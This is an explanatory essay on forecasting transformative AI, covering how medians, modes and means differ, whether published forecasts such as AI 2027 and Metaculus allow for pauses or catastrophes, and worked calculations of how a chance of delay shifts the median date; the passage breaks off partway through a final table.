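# How a Pause, a Catastrophe or Model Error Changes the Forecast Date of Transformative AI

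## What does a median date for transformative AI mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most people who forecast its arrival summarize their view with a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. This date often leaves out disruptions such as wars and political decisions, although readers tend to assume it accounts for them. It may or may not allow for an agreement to slow AI development, a pandemic, or an error in the forecaster's own model. Estimating how far any of these would shift the median requires the probabilities the forecaster gives to different dates and a clear definition of the event being forecast.

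### The event behind the date

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition does not specify how to tell when such a change has happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that forecasters often replace the definition with something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

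Most current forecasts instead predict when AI will reach a particular capability. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do almost everything people can do. Definitions of AGI vary so much that the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has largely stopped using the term, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses more precise milestones.

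*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first milestone, Automated Coder, as the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's working test for TED-AI is whether a system with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

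None of these is transformative AI. An Automated Coder could run inside one company while the wider economy stays much the same. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well spread faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment, so we can't date transformative AI by just adding thirty years to a capability date.

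Other people forecast the dates of different events. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists several, including the first impact in the physical world and the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change what happens.

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much the choice of milestone matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. It is hard to see why the second would come 69 years after the first, and Sarma and colleagues treat much of the difference as an effect of how the survey framed its questions. Both dates look very late by the standards of 2026, but the gap between them is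 a good reason to distrust any date given without its milestone.

### One belief, several dates

A forecaster who gives a median of 2030 thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, not that it will arrive in that year. The median summarizes a probability distribution, which divides 100% of probability among all the possible arrival dates. There are two standard ways to draw the distribution. The cumulative curve shows, for each date, the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. It starts at zero and never falls. The density is the slope of that curve, so it is high around the likely dates, where the cumulative curve climbs steeply. The area under the density between two dates is the chance that the milestone arrives between them.

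A simple formula makes this concrete. It is an illustration and not a forecast of anything; its one merit is that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Let the chance that the milestone arrives within t years from now be

F(t) = t² / (t² + 16)

| Years from now (t) | Calculation | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 / 20 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 / 32 | 50% |
| 6 | 36 / 52 | 69% |
| 10 | 100 / 116 | 86% |
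| 20 | 400 / 416 | 96% |

The median is the date at which the cumulative curve crosses 50%, here 4.0 years. Similarly, the 10th percentile is the date with a 10% chance of arrival by then, and the 90th is the date with a 90% chance. Solving F(t) = p for t gives t = 4 × √(p / (1 − p)), which puts the 10th percentile at 1.3 years and the 90th at 12 years.

The mode is the single most likely arrival date, where the density peaks. In this example the density is 32t / (t² + 16)², which peaks at t = 4/√3, or about 2.3 years, well before the median. The chance that the milestone has arrived by then is only 25%. The chances of arrival in each of the first five years are roughly 6%, 14%, 16%, 14% and 11%, so even a forecast of the most likely year, the third, would be wrong about five times out of six.

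The mean is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability. It equals the area between the cumulative curve and the 100% line, which here is exactly 2π, or about 6.3 years. The chance of arrival by then is 71%. The mean is this late because there is a small probability of very late arrival. The 4% of probability that lies beyond twenty years accounts for a quarter of the mean.

The same belief therefore yields a "timeline" of 2.3, 4.0 or 6.3 years, depending on which summary the speaker has in mind. This has caused confusion about *AI 2027*, which describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Many readers took that year for its authors' median. *Introducing AI 2027*, an accompanying blog post on Astral Codex Ten, explained that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, while 2027 remained his most likely year. One of the authors later made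 the same correction in the discussion thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, explaining that the scenario was faster than the authors' medians and close to most of their modes.

A reader in that thread also noted that if an author writes a scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next, the end date will be earlier than the true mode. Suppose a scenario has two stages, and each has the same chance of finishing at every moment and lasts a year on average. The most likely length of either stage alone is close to zero, because the probability density is highest at the start, but the most likely total is one year.

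Some forecasters don't give a median, only a probability of arrival by some date, which is one point on the cumulative curve. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. The median is before 2028 for anyone whose probability is above 50%, and later for anyone below that. How much later depends on how fast the curve climbs afterwards, which a single probability doesn't show.

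### Why the late dates stretch out

In the example, the 10th percentile is less than three years before the median and the 90th is eight years after it. Statisticians call this a long right tail. Nearly all published AI forecasts have one, and it is usually longer than this. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for full coding automation at mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. His 10th percentile was therefore five years before his median, and his 90th was more than fifty years after it. Kokotajlo expected faster progress but still gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. Both have since moved their forecasts much earlier.

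A forecast with a near median extends further after the median than before it, partly because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today, while there is no limit on how late it could arrive.

The rest comes from how progress turns into dates. Suppose a milestone lies 12 steps away and progress runs at 2, 3 or 4 steps a year. The milestone then arrives in 6, 4 or 3 years. Progress that is one step a year slower than the middle case adds two years, while progress that is one step faster saves only one. Symmetrical uncertainty about speed therefore produces lopsided uncertainty about dates. There is also reason to think that progress slows over time in the slow cases. In a reply to a reader of its December 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project pointed out that growth in computing power and in human research labour is slower the further ahead one projects. If the milestone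 does not arrive while those inputs are growing quickly, each remaining step takes longer.

Current methods may also lack something nobody has thought of yet. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed forecasts from 2022 and earlier, and found that models based on broad historical base rates put the most probability on very late dates. Tom Davidson's model of that kind gave only a 20% chance of arrival by 2100, so it had no median this century. Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from the computing power of the brain, gave 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI interprets the very late dates as futures in which AI needs several breakthroughs that no one can foresee. These forecasts are now out of date, but they show how much probability a careful forecaster may leave for dates far beyond the median.

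In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that when experts still disagree after years of looking at the same evidence, most people should hold a broad distribution over dates, with a good deal of probability on later ones, instead of choosing which expert to believe. Someone can accept this and still think the near dates are much more probable than they were a year ago, because a distribution can extend far into the future while half of its probability lies within the next few years.

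### When the answer might be "never"

Transformative AI may never arrive. A catastrophe unrelated to AI could destroy the capacity to build it, or governments could ban it and the ban could hold indefinitely. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (Koby Lewis, 2026) explains that if there is any chance AGI never arrives, the distribution of arrival dates has no finite average. If "never" counts as an infinitely distant date, even a 1% chance of it makes the average infinite, and if it doesn't count as a date, the average can't be calculated. Someone who says "I have a two-year timeline" therefore can't mean the average, though a listener may well assume they do.

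A forecast can still have a median date when it gives some probability to "never". If "never" has a 10% chance in the earlier illustration and the other 90% of probability follows the same curve as before, the cumulative curve levels off at 90%. It still crosses 50%, at the point where 0.9 × F(t) = 0.5, which is 4.5 years instead of 4.0. The forecaster does not need to decide how far away "never" is, because the median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it. The median fails only when the chance of "never" reaches 50%, because the curve then never rises above 50%.

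We can still use a mean if we average only over the cases in which AGI arrives. Lewis calls this the conditional mean. In the example it is 6.3 years, the same as before "never" was included as a possible outcome. This makes it a poor way to judge delays, because a forecaster could raise the chance of a permanent ban from 1% to 40% without changing the conditional mean.

Lewis guesses that most people who quote a timeline mean the median, because forecasters usually use it when they define their measure explicitly, as on the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold. This seems right for published forecasts, but people are less consistent in conversation. One reader told Lewis that he usually thinks in terms of the mode, which makes his timelines sound shorter. Lewis suggests that people name the measure they are using. He also suggests that they say so if they give "never" more than a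 negligible chance, though few people report this.

### Three reasons a date can slip

A technical forecast estimates when a milestone would arrive if nothing outside the technology slowed the work. The real date can be later for three reasons. The first is a coordinated slowdown, in which companies or governments agree to develop the most advanced AI more slowly than they could. A pause is a coordinated slowdown in which some of the activity stops. The second is a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as a war between great powers, a pandemic or a depression. The third is model error, in which nothing slowed the work but the technical forecast was wrong by more than its own range of uncertainty allowed.

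A pause, a catastrophe and model error each change the shape of the probability curve as well as its position, so a forecaster cannot just add a few years to the median. The right adjustment also depends on whether the curve already includes the delays. Some forecasters deliberately leave out pauses and catastrophes. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), for example, assumed no pandemic, no nuclear war and no slowdown by governments or AI companies.

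## Do published forecasts already allow for delays, and should they?

Some published forecasts allow for delays, but few forecasters say whether theirs do, so readers usually have to guess. The AI Futures Project now leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its dates. Metaculus users ought to include them, because they are forecasting when events will actually happen.

### What each forecast assumes

In the big survey of AI researchers reported in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every task (median 2047), and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They gave no such instruction for the survey's other main milestone, the automation of all occupations (median 2116).

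The instruction clearly rules out a world war or a pandemic that closes laboratories, but it is less clear about a pause. A treaty that limits the training of large AI models would leave most of science untouched, so respondents might disagree about whether it counts as a disruption. The researchers were stricter about 39 narrower tasks. They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to, and they told respondents to ignore whether it would. Under that definition, a company's decision not to build a system it could build does not delay the date.

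Grace and colleagues suggest that the missing instruction could conceivably explain the gap of almost seventy years between the two medians, if respondents expected a great disruption to science. But respondents would have to be very pessimistic. If they thought full automation had an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 without a disruption, they would need to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that delays it until after 2116 to lower the overall chance to 50% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). It seems more likely that the questions about particular jobs, which came just before, made people think of obstacles, a possibility Grace and colleagues also mention.

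On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. In June 2026 their median was February 2033, and the range shown with it was 2029 to 2041. For a "weakly general" system, the median was June 2028. Under the rules of the first question, which Manifold copied for *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The rules contain no exception for delays, so if a treaty stopped all development until 2040, a forecast of 2033 would be wrong. Secrecy would also delay the date, because the system has to be public.

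The Metaculus dates are unconditional, at least in principle. But we don't know how many of the 1,900 forecasters considered pauses or wars, and anyone who copied a technical forecast left them out.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* is harder to classify because he attaches no condition to his numbers. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that he forecasts mainly to learn the deadline for making AI safe or pausing its development. A deadline for pausing only makes sense if the forecast assumes no pause. But his essay also imagines a 2035 in which China has invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main source of chips, which suggests that the forecast allows for such disruptions. Readers therefore can't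 be sure whether 2038 already includes the delays they might want to add.

Another reader replied with a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, again without stating a condition. The reader did say, as forecasters usually don't, that these numbers were close to their own view before deferring to other experts, and that deferring would make the median somewhat later.

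Zvi is clearer about delays. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down", and he adds that the dates get later if companies or governments do act.

| Forecast | Milestone | Latest date | What it assumes about delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
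| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Nobody acts to slow AI |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science; unclear on pauses |
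| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | All occupations automatable | Median 2116 | Nothing stated |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | First weakly general AI system | Median June 2028 | Nothing excluded |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | First general AI system | Median February 2033 | Nothing excluded |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | Nothing stated |
| A reader's reply to Ord, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 50% within five years | Nothing stated |

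### The AI Futures Project changes its definition

In April 2025, AI 2027 published two kinds of forecast date on the same page for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the later Automated Coder. The main chart assumed no catastrophes, slowdowns or serious supply chain disruptions. The summary table also had an "all-things-considered" row, which allowed for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Eli Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030.

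Looking back in August 2026, Lifland explained that he had moved his date later because of "unknown unknowns", meaning possible mistakes in the model. Without that explanation, a reader would naturally have attributed some of the difference to politics.

For more than a year, it remained unclear whether the forecasts allowed for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in the spring, gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030, but did not state whether those dates allowed for one.

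Lifland and colleagues decided on 16 August 2026 that all their forecasts from then on would be conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had not been clear about whether they were forecasting when milestones would actually appear, or when they would appear if, for example, no government stepped in to slow AI down. Their supplementary materials had implied that they adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They thought the conditional forecasts would be more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown, and they edited the supplementary materials to match.

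The new definition makes the group's forecasts harder to compare over time. Between the spring and August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. Some of that shift could come from the new definition rather than new evidence, but probably only a small part, since the forecasters say they had hardly considered slowdowns before.

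The August percentiles also show that much of the long right tail has nothing to do with politics. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, his colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2050, and Lifland's was October 2070. Lifland therefore saw a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would take more than 44 years even if nobody tried to slow it down. These dates do still allow for model error, which is partly why Lifland and Halstead both moved theirs later than the model's output.

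In November the group moved its dates much earlier, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. An AI that can replace a company's researchers could presumably replace its programmers too, so the August medians of 2029 and 2030 for the Automated Coder are out of date.

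The condition also changed, perhaps by accident. The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, this means the November date should allow for a pandemic that shuts chip factories, since that slowdown would not be deliberate, while the August dates should not. The difference hardly matters for a forecast about the next thirteen months, but it would matter a good deal for a date in 2070.

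### Two ways to misread a date

Readers can mistakenly add a delay that the forecaster has already counted. Suppose a forecaster has a technical median of 2030, thinks that pauses and wars will push it to 2032, and publishes 2032. A reader with the same opinions who mistakes 2032 for a technical forecast will add two years, get 2034, and wrongly appear to disagree with the forecaster.

The Metaculus dates carry the greatest risk of double counting. Adding two years to February 2033 for a possible pause counts the pause twice, to the extent that the forecasters already took it into account. It is right to add time for a pause to the AI Futures Project's August dates, but not for model error, which Lifland and Halstead have already allowed for.

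Forecasters can make a milder version of the same mistake when they extend a trend. Sarma and colleagues cite the finding that the length of research-like tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. That period included the COVID-19 pandemic and American limits on chip exports to China. If either slowed AI progress, the seven-month doubling time already reflects the delay. A forecaster who extends the trend should add time only for disruptions that are worse or more frequent than those since 2019.

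Averaging makes the problem harder to fix. Anyone who averages the Metaculus date with an AI Futures Project date gets a number that allows for about half of the chance of a pause, and no simple correction will repair it. (The two also forecast different milestones, which is a separate reason not to do it.)

The opposite mistake is to read a conditional date as a prediction of what will happen. The November post makes this easy, because its title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition, which appears only in brackets in the body. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster.) Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028. If the two are independent, the chance that it arrives in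 2027 is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, which makes arrival that year less likely than not even though nobody's view of the technology has changed.

People can make the same mistake when judging a forecast afterwards. If companies paused in the spring of 2027 and the year ended without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the November forecast would not have failed, because it was conditional on there being no pause.

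This also gives a forecaster an easy excuse if the forecast turns out wrong. A company that spends an extra month on safety tests is already moving slower than is technically feasible, so the August condition, taken literally, is never met. The word "substantial" in the November version helps, but readers still need to know how long a slowdown must last to count. A forecaster could settle this in advance by naming a threshold, such as a six-month delay at the leading company.

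### Which date should a forecaster publish?

The best argument for conditional dates is that they separate questions on which people disagree for different reasons. If one forecaster gives 2028 and another 2033 for the same milestone, and both dates allow for possible delays, we can't tell whether they disagree about AI or about politics. Conditional dates also make it clearer which part of a forecast new evidence should change. METR's estimate was a reason to move the technical date, and a treaty between the United States and China would be a reason to raise the chance of a slowdown. A reader can work out an unconditional date from the technical forecast and the chance and length of a slowdown, but can't recover those parts from the unconditional date alone.

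People who want a pause need the conditional date for another reason, which is to know how long they have to arrange one. If the date included the chance of a pause, growing support for a pause would make the date later, so a pause would look less urgent as it became more likely.

Some people go further and object to forecasting a pause at all. One participant in an online debate about *AI 2027* compared it to estimating the probability of your own divorce, arguing that when you have a real say in the outcome, you should decide what to do instead of predicting what will happen. The other participant replied that they could still estimate how likely a long pause would be if they were hit by a bus tomorrow, and that this estimate was the same as their original one. They accepted that the chance would fall to almost nothing if everyone who reasons as they do gave up.

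The reply seems right for nearly everybody. A pension fund has no influence over a treaty, so it can forecast one like any other outside event. The objection has more force for a president who could sign the treaty, or for the head of a leading AI company.

Unconditional dates are more useful to most people who use forecasts, because they need to plan for what will actually happen, including any delays. A company signing a twenty-year lease on a data centre cares when demand will arrive, whatever the reason for any delay, and so does a ministry deciding how many radiologists to train. For them, a full-speed date is too early on average, since wars and pauses mostly cause delays. Unconditional forecasts, such as the one on Metaculus, are also easier to check, because they can be scored whatever happens, while a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met.

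Prediction markets offer few conditional questions, partly because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they have to refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met, and such questions attract fewer customers. AI forecasters could answer these questions instead, since they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions and are available at any time. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions, but expected them to improve gradually.

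The same article raises a deeper problem, that a conditional forecast does not measure cause and effect. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to be two or ten years away. Fast progress alarms governments, so they would pause AI in 80% of the fast cases but only 20% of the slow ones. The table shows what happens in 100 such worlds.

| | Governments pause | No pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone two years away | 40 | 10 | 50 |
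| Milestone ten years away | 10 | 40 | 50 |

There is no pause in 50 of the worlds, and the milestone is two years away in only 10 of those. In a market on whether the milestone will arrive within two years if there is no pause, the correct probability would therefore be 20%. The technical chance, meaning the chance if nobody were able to pause, is 50%. The phrase "if there is no pause" can refer to either probability. The AI Futures Project wants the technical chance, and can get it by running a model that leaves out governments. A market would give the 20%, and people would be likely to misread it as good news about the technology.

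Sarma and colleagues favour conditional questions because they help people who have to plan. They argue that decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how decisions change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend building forecasts around questions such as how the expected dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

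A government weighing an agreement with China needs to know when the milestone would arrive with and without the agreement, so a forecast that only assumes full-speed development is not enough. In August, the AI Futures Project took a step toward such comparisons by adding a simulation of the leading company's training runs to its model. Lifland and colleagues say the model can now predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

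Forecasters can publish both the full-speed date and the date they actually expect, together with the chance of a slowdown that accounts for the difference. Readers would then know which date was which, and investors could use one and campaigners the other.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect whether a pause happens. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity, and their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. It began as a description of the past, but the American chip industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies planned their research to avoid falling behind it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

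AI forecasts can affect how soon the technology arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. But a forecast of a near date may also alarm governments into regulating or calling for a pause, even as it pushes companies to race, and it is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

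The November forecast is openly meant to influence events. Lifland and colleagues predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, then call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, the milestone will probably not arrive in 2027. Their forecast of what would happen without a pause could still be correct, but nobody could check it.

An unconditional forecaster has a harder task, because the published date has to account for how people will react to it. Suppose everyone believes whatever date a famous forecaster publishes. If that date is 2028, the alarm leads to a long pause and the true median becomes 2031. If it is 2031, people relax, a pause is unlikely, and the true median is 2029. Both forecasts are wrong because people believed them. If the true median changes linearly between those two cases, 2029.8 is the only date that is still correct once it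 is published.

No real forecaster has that much influence, but the example shows why a forecaster who expects to be believed can't estimate the chance of a pause first and then treat it as fixed when publishing the date. It also gives readers a reason to compare dates from people campaigning for a pause with dates from people who are not. That check has limits. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be in the same direction.

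## How does a chance of delay move the median?

Multiplying the probability of a delay by its length gives the change in the mean date, but the median can move by a different amount. A 30% chance of a five-year pause adds a year and a half to the mean, while the median in the example below moves by two years. With other numbers, the median moves much less than the product of probability and length, or does not exist.

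### Mixing two futures

The example uses the curve from the first section, F(t) = t² / (t² + 16), which has a median of 4.0 years. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments agree on a pause that starts today and delays the milestone by five years. Suppose also that the chance of a pause doesn't depend on how fast the technology is moving.

Without a pause, the chance of arrival within t years is F(t). With one, the milestone arrives within t years only if it would have arrived within t − 5 years at full speed, so the chance is F(t − 5), which is zero for the first five years. The overall chance is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each future is. For a delay of D years that has probability p, it is

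G(t) = (1 − p) × F(t) + p × F(t − D)

Statisticians call G a mixture distribution. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also used a mixture, to combine three methods of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive. Each forecaster chose their own weights for the methods.

| Years from now | Chance of arrival with no pause | Chance with a five-year pause | Mixture (70% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
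| 2 | 20.0% | 0% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 0% | 35.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 5.9% | 50.2% |
| 8 | 80.0% | 36.0% | 66.8% |
| 10 | 86.2% | 61.0% | 78.6% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

The mixture crosses 50% just before year 6, at 5.97 years, so the median moves from 4.0 to 6.0. (The most likely date stays where it was, for reasons the next section explains.)

### Why multiplying works only for short delays

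In 100 such futures, 30 have the milestone five years later and 70 are unchanged. The mean date therefore moves by 30 × 5 / 100, or 1.5 years, from 6.3 to 7.8. The mean moves by exactly pD, whatever the shape of the curve.

Adding pD to the median amounts to averaging the medians of the two futures: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5 years. But the chance of arrival within 5.5 years is only 46%. To see what went wrong, set G(m) to 50% and rearrange. The new median m then satisfies

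F(m) − 50% = p × [F(m) − F(m − D)]

The left side is how much probability the forecaster gains by moving the median later than 4.0 years. The right side is how much probability the possible delay removes from the period before m. That probability comes from arrivals that would have fallen in the last D years of the period.

A probability p of a short delay of D years moves the median later by about pD years. The probability density is nearly constant over the few years around the median, so the delay shifts about pD years' worth of probability past the old median, and the new median must be about that much later. For example, a 30% chance of a one-year delay moves the median by 0.33 years, close to the 0.30 years that multiplying gives.

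A five-year delay removes arrivals from roughly year 1 to year 6, which includes the likeliest dates, around 2.3 years. Only dates after year 4 can replace them, and each of those years holds less probability, so the median has to move by more than pD. With a much longer delay, no arrivals before m remain in the delayed future, so lengthening the delay further does not change the median.

| Length of delay (30% chance) | pD, which is also the move in the mean | Move in the median | New median |
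|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.6 years | 0.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 3 years | 0.9 years | 1.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 5 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 20 years | 6.0 years | 2.3 years | 6.3 years |

In this example, pD is too small for delays of up to about eight years and too large for longer ones. Whether a delay is short depends on the forecast. A one-year delay is short when the likely dates are spread over decades, but long when most of the probability lies in the next eighteen months.

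### Very long delays

When a delay is long enough, the delayed future contributes nothing before the new median. The formula becomes (1 − p) × F(m) = 1/2, as in the first section's example of a 10% chance of "never", so

F(m) = 1 / (2(1 − p))

For the illustrative curve this simplifies to m = 4 / √(1 − 2p).

| Chance of a very long delay | Percentile of the technical forecast that becomes the new median | New median |
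|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6th | 4.5 years |
| 20% | 62.5th | 5.2 years |
| 30% | 71.4th | 6.3 years |
| 40% | 83.3rd | 8.9 years |
| 50% | 100th | None |

A delay doesn't have to be enormous to count as very long. The formula is exact once the delay is at least as long as the new median. At a 30% chance, a seven-year treaty and a permanent ban both give 6.3 years, so a forecaster who is sure that any pause would last at least that long can skip the argument about its exact length. (The mean still depends on it.)

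The median rises faster as the probability of a delay approaches one half. Going from 10% to 20% adds 0.7 years to the median, and going from 30% to 40% adds 2.6. At 45% the median is 12.6 years, and at 49% it is 28.3. Two people who agree about the technology but differ by only four percentage points on the chance of a political delay could therefore publish medians nearly 16 years apart.

Statisticians call this limit the breakdown point, the share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the ordinary median it is one half, as *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) confirms for data in one dimension. A related result in *Robust nonparametric inference for the median* provides a check on the arithmetic. If a share p of the probability moves far to the right, the old median becomes the (1 − p)/2 quantile of the new distribution. With p = 0.3 that is the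 35th percentile, which matches the 35% chance of arrival by year 4 in the first table.

At p = 0.5, a permanent delay leaves no median, but a delay of D years gives a new median m that solves m × (m − D) = 16. The median is 11.4 years for a ten-year delay and 20.8 years for a twenty-year one. If the delay is very long, its length makes up nearly all of the median at 50%, whereas it has no effect on the median at 30%.

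The long-delay formula needs only the percentiles of the technical forecast, so it also works when the forecast has no equation. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord worked out what Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied for American presidential terms. The forecast had a median of 2030 for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that. The cumulative chance is therefore 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

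If we treat Kokotajlo's forecast as a technical forecast, a 20% chance of a very long delay moves the median to the 62.5th percentile, which is almost exactly January 2033. A 30% chance moves it to the 71.4th percentile, which falls between January 2033 and January 2037. The 30% chance therefore moves the median by at least three years and perhaps six, compared with 2.3 years for the illustrative curve, although both medians were about four years away. The move is larger because Kokotajlo's forecast has a longer right tail, so the same amount of probability is spread over more years. The forecast is out of date, and the effect is smaller with the much nearer dates forecast in November 2026. If the illustrative curve had a median of one year instead of four, a 30% chance of a long delay would move the median by only seven months.

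Forecasters sometimes make a similar adjustment by judgment. The AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a member of the group, lowered these figures to 60% and 80% because he thought the model was overconfident. The long-delay formula gives almost the same results with p between 11% and 14%. Halstead was allowing for model error rather than a pause, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

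### A delay counts only if it comes first

In the examples so far, every delay starts today. Real delays take time to begin, and a pause that begins after the milestone can't delay it. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a five-year pause that would start on a known date.

| Pause would start in | Chance that the milestone is still to come | New median | Move in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 6.0 years | 1.50 years |
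| 1 year | 94% | 6.0 years | 1.41 years |
| 2 years | 80% | 5.2 years | 1.20 years |
| 3 years | 64% | 4.5 years | 0.96 years |
| 4 years | 50% | 4.0 years | 0.75 years |

In the third row, the cumulative curve reaches 20% at year 2 and, if the pause happens, stays flat until year 7. Between those years, the overall chance is 0.7 × F(t) + 0.3 × 20%, where F(t) is the cumulative chance without a pause. The overall chance reaches 50% when F(t) is 62.9%, at 5.2 years.

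A delay that can't begin before the technical median doesn't move the median, however likely or long the delay is, because half the probability falls before it starts. For example, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate can't move a four-year median. It would still push back the mean, because it would delay all the later arrivals.

Usually nobody knows when a delay would begin, so a forecaster can at most estimate a hazard rate, the chance per year that it begins if it hasn't already. Medical statisticians have dealt with the same problem for decades. A patient in a cancer study may die of something else before the cancer returns, and the researchers then never learn when it would have returned. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) describes events that happen first in this way as competing risks.

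Let f(s) be the density of the technical forecast at date s, and let S(s) be the chance that no permanent stop has occurred by then. If the two are independent,

chance of arrival by t = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × S(s) ds

This means taking each possible date in turn and counting an arrival only in the futures where nothing has stopped it first. *Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence* has the same integral in another form, which multiplies the hazard of the disease by the chance that a woman has so far neither developed it nor died of another cause. Either way, a forecaster needs the hazards of both the event of interest and the competing event.

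Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a permanent stop. A table with one row per year is enough to find the median.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year at full speed | Chance of no stop by mid-year | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 97.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
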